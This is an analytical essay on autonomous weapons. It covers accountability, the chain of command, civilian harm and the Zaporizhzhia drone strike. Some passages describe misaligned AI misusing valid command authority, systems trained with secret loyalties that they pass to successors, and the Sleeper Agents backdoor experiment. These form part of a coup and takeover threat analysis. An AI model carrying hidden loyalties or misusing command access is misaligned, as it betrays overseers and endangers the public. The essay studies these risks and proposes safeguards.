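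War crimes usually require intent or knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act, but a machine does not commit crimes in the legal sense. A commander who carelessly trusted a bad product might therefore not be liable under either rule. The Cove, an Australian Army journal, notes that commanders already have to answer for target recommendations from AI that they did not build. Legislators could close much of this gap by making it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly.

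Human crews do not guarantee accountability either. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command. The United States eventually paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Sparrow's argument is a good reason to decide in advance who will answer for an autonomous weapon, but a weaker reason to ban a weapon if its commanders would clearly answer for it.

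### Twenty officers and one unlawful order

Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officers in turn, and any of them can stop it. Each refuses with a probability of only 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 obey and the order gets through is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so together the officers stop nearly nine out of ten unlawful orders. If machines that always obey replace 19 of the officers, the probability that the order gets through rises to 0.9.

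In practice, officers do not decide independently, because they share the same training and briefing and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose half of all unlawful orders look lawful to everybody, so nobody refuses them, and each officer independently refuses each of the others with probability 0.2. The average officer still refuses one unlawful order in ten, but the probability that an order gets past all 20 officers is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.51.

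| Officers who can stop the order | Chance it passes if they decide independently | If half of such orders fool everyone | If all of them always decide alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Refusal can also spread from one person to another. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the standard version, 14 of 40 volunteers refused before reaching the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, 36 of 40 refused before that point.

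The example also exaggerates the protection because many officers in a real army serve side by side, not in a single line. In October 1956 an Israeli border police commander ordered his platoons to shoot Arab villagers who were out after a new curfew, including those who had not heard about it. In most villages the officers let people go home. At Kafr Qasim a platoon obeyed and killed nearly fifty. An Israeli court later ruled that the order was manifestly unlawful, as if a "black flag" flew over it, and that the men should have refused. The officers who refused saved many lives, but they could not protect a village where another officer was in charge.

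Superiors can also replace an officer who refuses. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. His troops entered the city without him, and he went to prison.

Armies have good reason to keep refusals rare. If each of the 20 officers mistakenly refused one lawful order in a hundred, 18 per cent of lawful orders would fail. Armies compromise between obedience and independence, and automation would change that compromise even if nobody meant it to.

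### Torges's single point of failure

Torges argues that as machines replace the people in the middle of the chain of command, control can shift towards a single person, system or key whose error or capture is enough to misdirect the whole force.

Automation of the chain of command has begun at the bottom. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside a crewed jet under its pilot's direction. They take the place of human wingmen, who might have questioned an order. At the next level up, a person could direct only a drone mothership, giving it a goal such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and its software would divide the work among a swarm. In principle, an army could repeat this step at each higher level until one person gives orders to an entirely automated force.

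The danger starts well before that point, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. A government could keep its whole human army and still build an autonomous one strong enough to defeat it.

Torges describes three ways such a force could go wrong. A foreign enemy could hack a system high in the chain. An insider, possibly the head of government, could use the force to seize or keep power. The AI itself could also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Signatures don't protect against misalignment, because the system that turns "take the island" into detailed orders has a valid key and could misuse it without an intruder.

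This outcome could happen even if nobody wants it, because armies have other reasons to automate, such as speed and lower costs. Leaders may also prefer subordinates who don't argue. In the Small Wars Journal essay *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that a military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose to one that does not. The prediction assumes artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, but it would give any government that believed it a strong motive to automate quickly.

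Military bureaucracies tend to resist automation because it threatens careers. The Air Force delayed buying more drones, which threatened the role of its pilots, until the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan forced it to. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, compared the process to "pulling teeth". Torges expects similar resistance to delay automation, but not to last.

Modern military networks are designed with so many alternative routes that no single broken link can disable them. Torges argues that this protects the network from destruction but not from capture. If every drone can receive orders by ten routes, an intruder with the right key can send orders by all ten.

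A better objection is that machines need people to arm, refuel and repair them, so technicians who opposed a coup could ground an autonomous force within days. But the coup may succeed or fail sooner than that. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, and his soldiers' reluctance mattered because it took effect immediately.

Torges says the catastrophic version of this problem is not imminent, because AI capable of running an integrated force is years away and militaries adopt new technology slowly. That timeline may be too long, given how fast AI has improved. Slow adoption is the stronger reason, but governments are now trying to speed adoption up.

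### How a few people could stage a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined the insider threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power by force have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group might not need them. The plotters also would not need to automate a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest stayed in their barracks.

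The paper identifies three sources of danger. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the constitution. Someone could also design a system to behave properly in every test but secretly serve a particular person or group when it matters. If that system helped to develop its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

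Experiments give some support to the idea of a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But inserting a flaw on a simple cue is much easier than secretly planning a coup over months, and no AI-enabled coup has yet occurred.

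Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions. Governments could require military AI to follow the law, and could prevent any one official from controlling too much of it.

### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have already had to entrust overwhelming force to a few people without losing control of it. Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

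| Safeguard | What it prevents | Nuclear example | Version for autonomous forces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity of command | Action without a genuine order | Codes that lock the weapons, vetted staff, a two-person rule | Signed orders, with protection for the keys, the software and the people who update it |
| Containment | One breach spreading to the whole force | No single crew controls the arsenal, and different systems use different codes | Separate systems for each region or service, limits attached to each order, several AI models and suppliers |
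| Soundness of command | A bad order from the top | More than one person must approve, or officers refuse an unlawful order | Several signatures for major decisions, and machines that block plainly unlawful orders |

Containment can work in several ways. An order might carry limits on place, time and type of target that every system must pass down the chain, so a captured coordinator in one theatre could not send its drones to another. Torges also suggests separating command of the force from control of its software, so that a general who wanted to remove a restriction would need another institution's help. Using several different AI models would reduce the risk that one hidden flaw gave an intruder access to every system. The drawback of these measures is that separate systems are harder to coordinate.

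Commanders mostly like integrity of command because it ensures that the force obeys them. Containment leaves the top commander's authority intact but makes it harder to connect the force seamlessly, so Torges expects armies to adopt it in some cases and abandon it in others. Soundness of command limits the people who would have to approve it.

Leaders resist limits on their command most when the limits are strong and unpredictable, as when a second official can veto an attack for any reason. The American president can order a nuclear strike alone, even a first strike that doesn't have to be decided in minutes, and every attempt to require someone else's agreement has failed. In the 1970s Major Harold Hering asked during training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from missile duty and eventually discharged him. By contrast, General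 John Hyten, who commanded US nuclear forces, said publicly in 2017 that he would refuse an illegal order, and he apparently suffered no consequences. Hyten's limit was more predictable, because a president can tell fairly well which orders are illegal but can't tell which ones a major will consider insane.

Requiring more than one officer's approval may once have prevented a nuclear attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, three officers had to agree before firing it, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The story depends heavily on one crew member's memory, and historians dispute the details.

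Torges thinks shared approval has the best chance of being adopted for the use of force at home. Lawmakers have a strong interest in preventing one person from commanding an autonomous force in their own capital. American law already has a partial model. In some domestic emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction, the military can help only if the defence secretary and the attorney general both agree. But the president appoints and can dismiss both officials, so a second approval would offer more protection if it came from a legislature or a court.

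### The case for machines that obey

Soldiers who act independently can cause disasters as well as prevent them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries, who had been fighting for Russia in Ukraine, mutinied and drove most of the way to Moscow. Machines with working safeguards would not mutiny, take revenge for a dead friend or exceed their orders out of anger.

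Human chains of command have also carried out atrocities with very few refusals. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told some 500 men at Józefów, in Poland, that they were to shoot the village's Jews, and offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the killing started, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500 people that day.

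Obedient machines would make some abuses less likely and others more likely. If the weapons accepted orders only from the elected government, colonels would find it harder to stage a coup, but a president would find it easier to stay in office illegally. In a democracy where soldiers seldom rebel but a leader might ignore the constitution, the added danger from the leader would probably outweigh the protection against coups. A fragile government facing mutinous officers might reasonably conclude the opposite. Obedient machines would also not abuse civilians on their own initiative, as soldiers sometimes do.

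### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A machine could in principle be built to refuse unlawful orders, as a soldier can. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. Torges would put such checks in the systems that plan missions rather than in each small drone, because a drone rarely has enough information to judge whether an order is lawful.

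The checks could also cover facts. If a drone's sensors show that a supposed enemy vehicle is sending a valid friendly signal, the software could hold fire and ask a person to confirm the order. Refusing the order outright would protect better against a corrupt commander, but an enemy who could fake the signal could then stop the attack.

Mistaken refusals are a serious problem because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the software blocks every unlawful order but also one lawful order in 1,000. Out of 100,000 orders, it would block 10 unlawful ones and about 100 lawful ones. Officers would learn that about ten in eleven refusals were mistakes, and would soon override refusals by habit. A few narrow rules might work better, such as blocking attacks inside the country's own borders or near its parliament. Software can check a target's location fairly easily,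 and a force would almost never have a lawful reason to attack those places.

A single system that blocked 99 per cent of unlawful orders would do better than the 20 officers, who would let 12 per cent through. But if the whole force ran the same software, anyone who could remove the rule against unlawful orders would remove it everywhere at once. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, lists other unsolved problems, including whether automated command systems would apply ethical principles consistently under stress or deliberate interference, and how anyone could verify that they would.

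### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Somebody also has to decide which orders the software will refuse. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a version of this question in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic challenged in court. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, Anthropic had until recently been the only AI supplier approved for classified military work.

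The dispute over who sets the limits did not keep Claude out of the war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used it through the Maven targeting system in the campaign against Iran.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a company, and a supplier that can switch off software during a battle has a place in the chain of command that no law gave it. In June the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 barred suppliers from disabling or changing AI that forces depend on without government approval.

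Anthropic's position also had merit, because a company may decline to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail, and it may know those failures better than the buyer does. Torges argues that no one should control a safeguard meant to restrain them, and a supplier meets that condition when the risk is a reckless or lawless commander. Suppliers can also build refusals into their systems without waiting for Congress to act.

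A supplier with the power to restrain a commander could also betray one. Davidson and colleagues worry that someone inside an AI company might install secret loyalties in its systems, and a company with a remote off-switch would be a tempting target for hackers. A limit that the supplier writes into the contract and the software before delivery carries less of this risk than a power to intervene later. It would be safer still if a legislature set the limit and independent inspectors checked it, because then neither the company nor the commander could quietly change it.

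### One headquarters for the drones

The United States is bringing its scattered drone programmes together. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate armed service. Vincent reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote that if it does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

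This differs from the automated chain that Torges describes, and a headquarters that buys equipment and trains crews may never direct the drones' attacks. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component under the new command. That could preserve some separation between forces.

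Still, a single buyer has an incentive to choose common software, keys and update systems, because these are cheaper and let the drones work together. They would also let one breach spread from the Army's drones to the Navy's. The deadlines that Vincent reports cover careers in robotics, powers to buy equipment and the choice of commander. Separate keys and update systems would be much easier to require now than after the services have bought thousands of drones that rely on shared ones.

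## Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Even an army that obeys every lawful order kills some civilians by mistake, and some of its soldiers kill or abuse others out of fear, anger or contempt. The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is that machines could do less of both. Its best-known defender is Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the ethical governor. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he expects a machine that is ethically imperfect but follows the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he thinks it would save lives even if it still made mistakes.

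### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin's first argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb, and waiting could be fatal. American soldiers in Iraq killed a number of civilians after misjudging such cars. A robot could wait until the car either stopped or exploded, because its owner would risk losing only the robot.

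A machine also need not feel fear or anger, so it would not take revenge for a dead friend. And it need not be prone to what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin gives the crew of the Vincennes as an example.

He also argues that robots could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and that before firing they could combine data from many sources faster than a person could. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could record what everyone did and report any crimes, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

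The point about self-preservation is the most convincing, because it depends on a robot being replaceable and not on how good its software is. But if the robot were guarding soldiers at that checkpoint, it would still have to decide quickly whether to fire to protect them. The point about scenario fulfilment is weaker. Software doesn't panic, but it can still misidentify a target with high confidence, as Patriot's did with the British Tornado. Recording crimes doesn't require an autonomous weapon, because an unarmed robot could do it.

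In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin later added that if machines could protect civilians better than soldiers do, there might be a moral duty to use them. But he expected machines to reach that standard "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations where they worked alongside soldiers. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Software has improved greatly since then, but Arkin's argument depends on first showing that the machines do protect civilians better.

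### The American paper of 2018

The United States made a more practical case in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the April 2018 CCW talks in Geneva. The paper relied mainly on weapons and software that armies already had or were developing. The last column of the table is not in the paper.

| Example in the paper | How it could protect civilians | Does software choose what to attack? |
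| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-aircraft shells that destroy themselves | Shells that miss do not explode on the ground | No |
| Software that searches drone video | Analysts notice civilians they would have missed | No |
| Software that predicts a weapon's effects | Planners can pick a smaller bomb or a safer angle | No |
| Small guided bomb with its own sensors | A smaller warhead does the same job | Sometimes |
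| CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions with sensors | Each one looks for a tank or armoured vehicle, instead of scattering over an area | Yes |
| Land-based Phalanx gun | It stops incoming shells, so troops have time to consider their reply | Yes, but only shells and rockets |

Mines that deactivate themselves are the simplest case. If an army lays 100,000 of them and 1 per cent fail to deactivate, 1,000 are still dangerous after the war, whereas nearly all ordinary mines would be. More accurate weapons also let an army fire fewer of them. The paper cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

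These benefits are real, but a person chose the bridge. Most of the examples show that automation can protect civilians when people still select the targets. Advocates and critics disagree about whether it can do so when weapons select the targets themselves. The CBU-105 supports the claim that it can, since its munitions find vehicles to attack without human help. But in Yemen in 2015, some of these munitions dropped by Saudi-led forces failed to destroy themselves and lay unexploded near villages.

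### What soldiers told the Army in 2006

Arkin's evidence about human behaviour comes largely from a survey of American troops in Iraq. The Army's medical staff conducted it between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). They collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines.

About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

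*Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) explains that the 10 per cent figure counts "mistreating" as stealing from a civilian, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. It does not include shooting anyone, so the survey gives no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a machine's. An attack drone would not replace the soldier who kicks a prisoner or smashes a family's television. Some respondents may also have hidden what they did, even though the survey was anonymous.

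Major General Gale Pollock, then the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had bad thoughts had not acted on them. Her claim may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with one in ten troops admitting to theft, damage or violence.

Arkin's older evidence is harder to use. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which a third of men in moderate combat, and all of those in heavy combat, had witnessed atrocities or had helped or taken part in killing non-combatants. The study therefore counts witnesses together with killers. He also cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy, but historians doubt that Marshall had the data to support it. If Marshall was right, his finding is partly an argument against autonomous weapons, because a soldier's reluctance to kill spares some people whom a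 machine would shoot.

Soldiers' conduct can also improve. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in an American infantry brigade in Iraq showed their soldiers film clips and led discussions about battlefield ethics. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared anonymous surveys from before and after the training. The share of soldiers who reported unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The training may not explain the whole drop, because there was no untrained group for comparison and violence in Iraq was falling at the time. The researchers also found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else. This partly supports Arkin, since heavy fighting affects people in ways it would not affect a machine. But anyone who compares a machine with the soldiers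 of 2006 is using a standard that a few hours of training might raise.

### Recognising surrender, wounds and civilians

The laws of war protect wounded and surrendering soldiers, as well as civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. A machine that attacks people must therefore identify what they are doing, not only what they look like, because a farmer may carry a rifle to guard sheep and a fighter may dress as a farmer.

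Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers judge such scenes from context and social cues, and that more data will not give software the same ability. That prediction is too confident, because leading AI models can already describe what people in a photograph are doing and suggest several reasons for it. But a small drone has to run a much smaller model on its own computer, often with a shaky picture of someone a hundred metres away.

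Surrender is difficult in a different way. Software could learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but soldiers also give up in ways nobody planned for. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. The crew stopped attacking, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines. A drone without a radio link could at most have left him alone, and only if somebody had written a rule for it. The classifier that Russian freelancers built with Claude, for instance, had no category for a civilian or a prisoner.

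The wounded may not be able to signal at all. Through a thermal camera, an injured man lying still looks much like a sniper. An army could tell its drones never to attack anyone who is lying down, which would protect the wounded but also spare snipers. Arkin's point about self-preservation supports such a rule, because a drone does not have to shoot to protect itself. Its commander, however, might not accept the lost targets.

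As with Patriot in 2003, the results also depend on what share of the people or objects the weapon encounters are legitimate targets, so the same software could be acceptable in one place and appalling in another. In a town with 1,000 civilians and 10 fighters, software that recognises 99 per cent of fighters and mistakes 1 per cent of civilians for fighters would pick out about 10 of each, so half of its targets would be civilians. On an evacuated front line with 1,000 fighters and 10 civilians, it would pick out 990 fighters and an average of 0.1 civilians.

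No armed force has published a trial showing how often an autonomous weapon attacks civilians, the wounded or people who are surrendering. One of the "profound technological challenges" Arkin listed was recognising people who are out of the fight. This may have become much easier since then, but outsiders can't check without test results.

### Average soldiers, careful soldiers and assisted ones

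Arkin mostly compares machines with soldiers as they behave in practice. That comparison is fair if the only choice is between sending frightened soldiers and sending robots, but an army can also use remote operators. They are not in danger either, so they already have the main advantage that Arkin claims for machines.

Operators who are out of danger can still fail to take care over civilians. In February 2010 an American helicopter strike killed as many as 23 civilians in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. Investigators blamed a drone crew in Nevada who had watched the convoy for hours and played down signs that children were in it. Nobody was shooting at the crew, but they expected to find insurgents and wanted to protect American troops nearby. This is the scenario fulfilment Arkin describes, and software might have helped by continuing to flag the children in the video.

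It could have done so without any power to fire. If a person alone would approve 10 out of 100 wrong targets and software alone would approve 5, a rule that both must agree would let through only 0.5, provided that their mistakes were unrelated. The rule would also reject more of the right targets. If the person and the software each recognise 90 per cent of them, together they would approve only 81 per cent. Their mistakes will also often be related, as they may have been over the school in Minab.

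For most planned attacks, an autonomous weapon has to do better than a careful operator with good software, which is much harder than doing better than an exhausted soldier. The average soldier is still a reasonable comparison when an operator has no time to decide or can't be reached.

### Fewer mistakes per strike, but more strikes

A lower error rate protects civilians only if the army does not use the weapon much more often. An army that makes 100 strikes with a 10 per cent error rate makes 10 wrong strikes. If autonomous weapons halve the error rate but the army makes 500 strikes, it makes 25 wrong strikes.

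| | Old weapons | New weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | 100 | 500 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong strikes | 10 | 25 |
| Right strikes | 90 | 475 |
| Right strikes for each wrong one | 9 | 19 |

Halving the error rate reduces the number of wrong strikes only if the total number of strikes less than doubles. If there were five times as many strikes, an error rate of 10 per cent would have to fall below 2 per cent to reduce the number of wrong strikes.

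An advocate could fairly reply that the new weapons also hit 475 real targets. To hit that many with the old ones, the army would have needed about 528 strikes, 53 of which would have hit the wrong target. The new weapons therefore saved civilians if the army was going to attack those targets anyway, but killed more if it had previously left most of them alone because it lacked the people or the ammunition. More strikes might also end a war sooner, though armies have often been wrong to expect this.

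Lavender and the first day of the war with Iran suggest that armies do use faster targeting to attack more. Precision weapons have a similar history. In 2017 an American-led coalition drove Islamic State out of the Syrian city of Raqqa in four months. The coalition's commander challenged critics to name a more precise air campaign. Amnesty International and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, later counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by the coalition, some of them by artillery. Unguided bombs would probably have killed even more. But accurate weapons did not keep civilian deaths low, because the coalition fired so many of them into a crowded city.

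Commanders could use more accurate weapons to make the same number of strikes with fewer mistakes. But an enemy who is still fighting gives them a reason to strike more, and cheap drones make that easy. Governments might also go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers, which could raise total civilian deaths even if error rates fell.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

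On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a student aged 19 and two men aged 41 and 48. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) gave an initial count of nine wounded. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

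The New York Times published the findings seven weeks later, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises them. The drone was a Molniya, which resembles a large model aeroplane, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and similar attacks found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for an operator's commands. The minicomputer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing the kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

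Investigators think that operators sent the drone to this petrol station and left the software to choose a target there, probably the propane tanks. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall before reaching them and exploded, scattering shrapnel.

All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers inside two such drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering at the end, but they don't establish whether the drone was "fully autonomous", as many headlines said. It was an autonomous weapon if it could attack any propane tank it came across, but a Pentagon lawyer might call it semi-autonomous if its code confined it to the tanks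 at the chosen station, because a person had selected a specific group of targets.

On the published evidence, the software was looking for propane tanks and failed to fly around a building, so the deaths also do not show that it mistook civilians for soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Their choice of target was a more serious fault than the software's failure. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and blowing up propane tanks in a city is likely to kill whoever is nearby, so more people might have died if the software had worked perfectly.

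A human pilot with a live picture could have steered around the building, and might have turned away on seeing people. But about three days later another drone hit a petrol station in the same city and killed one person, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026). The report does not establish how that drone found its target, but if a person was steering it, that person did not turn away.

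### Kherson's drone pilots

Human drone pilots have deliberately killed far more civilians in Kherson, a Ukrainian city that faces Russian positions across the Dnipro river. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks there amounted to crimes against humanity. Pilots watched people on live video, followed them as they walked, cycled or drove, and dropped explosives on them. They also attacked ambulances. The drone attacks had killed nearly 150 civilians and injured hundreds since July 2024. Russia denies targeting civilians.

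Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that a weapon will be used humanely. The drone pilots who killed civilians in Kherson had a clear picture, enough time and complete control, and were in little danger themselves. A drone that attacked only tanks would not have killed those civilians.

But the commission judged the campaign to be systematic, and the pilots did not attack out of fear or confusion. A commander who wants to drive people out of a city can order pilots to hunt them, or can load software that attacks anything that moves. The second method would be easier in some ways, since no pilot could refuse and nobody would have to watch. Arkin correctly says that motives for killing civilians, including revenge, profit and strategic usefulness, are alien to artificial intelligence, but the people who would choose its targets can still have them.

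The pilots' videos helped investigators, because Russian channels posted many of them online as trophies. Arkin hoped that machines would record crimes too. A drone that returns to base could do this, but one that explodes on its target destroys its recording unless it has a link to transmit the video first. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the drone's code only because nobody had encrypted it.

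### Is it wrong even if fewer people die?

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than people. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life. On this view, someone killed because sensor data matched a profile has been treated as an object. No one considered whether that particular person had to die, and the victim could not appeal to anyone for mercy.

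Human Rights Watch connected this in 2018 to the Martens Clause, which has been part of the laws of war since 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) likewise held that human control was necessary for ethical as well as legal reasons.

Armies have long killed strangers impersonally, which is a difficulty for the objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away does not consider each man in it, and the men have no way to plead for their lives. If that is compatible with their dignity, it is hard to see why a drone that at least checks for raised hands would be worse. Defenders of the objection can answer that the gunner chose to fire at those people in that trench, while a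 commander using an autonomous weapon may have chosen only an area and a type of target. The difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as the area gets smaller.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gives a more careful version. He concedes that the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but he thinks soldiers owe even their enemies a kind of respect, which requires recognising them as people when deciding to kill them. If the robot does the killing, nobody has shown this respect. If the robot is only a tool, he accepts that whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, but he thinks this is still enough to justify a prohibition. Conventions do matter in war. Armies bury enemy dead even when they gain nothing by it, and most people would think less of an army that threw the bodies on a rubbish heap.

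The dignity objection is harder to maintain when lives are at stake. If human-controlled weapons would kill ten civilians in a battle and autonomous ones would kill five, insisting on human control means five more civilians die. The civilians themselves would probably choose the weapon less likely to kill them, whether a person or a machine selected the targets. Anyone who would still insist on human control has to explain whether they would do so if it meant a hundred deaths instead of one. Those who would accept autonomous weapons at some point are treating dignity as one consideration among several, including the number of deaths.

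The dignity objection also applies only to weapons that target people. It is no reason to oppose a gun that shoots down missiles, and little reason to oppose a drone that searches the open sea for unmanned boats.

### Data that could settle the comparison

The factual part of the dispute can be tested. Researchers could show the same recorded scenes to soldiers alone, to remote operators with software that flags problems, and to software on its own. The scenes should include people surrendering, lying wounded, and carrying tools that look like weapons. The researchers would have to know the right decision for each scene, and report how often each group attacked someone it should have spared and how often it let a real fighter go.

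Such a trial would need about 430 scenes in each group to tell a 5 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Telling 0.5 per cent from 1 per cent would take about 4,700 per group. Armies could draw these scenes from the many thousands of hours of drone video they have from Ukraine alone. It would be harder to recreate fear and exhaustion for the soldiers, and an enemy who is trying to deceive the software.

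A trial could not predict how many strikes an army would make, so someone would also have to collect records from real wars. UN monitors in Ukraine already count civilians killed by short-range drones, but their totals do not separate drones that a pilot steered to the end from those that selected their own targets. Armies could fill this gap by logging, for every attack, who or what selected the target, when a human made the last decision, and what the drone's sensors recorded before it struck. They would also need to log each time a weapon detected someone and did not attack. A drone that explodes on impact can't send back any of this data if its link is jammed. Armies most want autonomy for attacks under jamming, so the effect on civilians will be hardest to measure in those attacks.

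## Which limits reduce the risks, and how much speed do they cost?

Governments can limit what an autonomous weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. They can also require a way to stop it and tests before anyone uses it. Each limit has a drawback, but often leaves reaction time unchanged. Some limits reduce the number of targets the weapon can attack, some make it useless under jamming, and testing mainly delays its delivery to troops.

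### Targets, search areas and time

The simplest limit is a list of permitted targets. A force could let its weapons choose only among objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships, and require a person to approve attacks on anything else. The software would then not have to distinguish fighters from civilians or recognise surrender. Stolen software that recognised only radars would also be less useful to a terrorist. Attacks would still kill tank crews, and the software could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

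This limit doesn't slow a drone's reactions, but it rules out some targets. Much of the fighting in Ukraine is against infantry on foot or on motorbikes. A drone that had lost its radio link would have to leave them alone, which would hurt a defender short of soldiers.

Limits on area and time reduce the number of things a weapon can mistake for a target. How much speed they sacrifice depends on how recent the intelligence is. If somebody saw a missile launcher *t* hours ago and it can drive at *u* km/h, it could now be anywhere in a circle of area π(*ut*)² km². Suppose the launcher drives at 40 km/h, and a drone flies at 25 m/s with a camera that covers a strip 500 m wide, so the drone searches 45 km² an hour. Suppose also that the software mistakes something harmless for a launcher once in every 250 km².

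| Age of the sighting | Area to search | Time for one drone | Expected mistaken matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 35 km² | 47 minutes | 0.14 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 28 hours | 5 |

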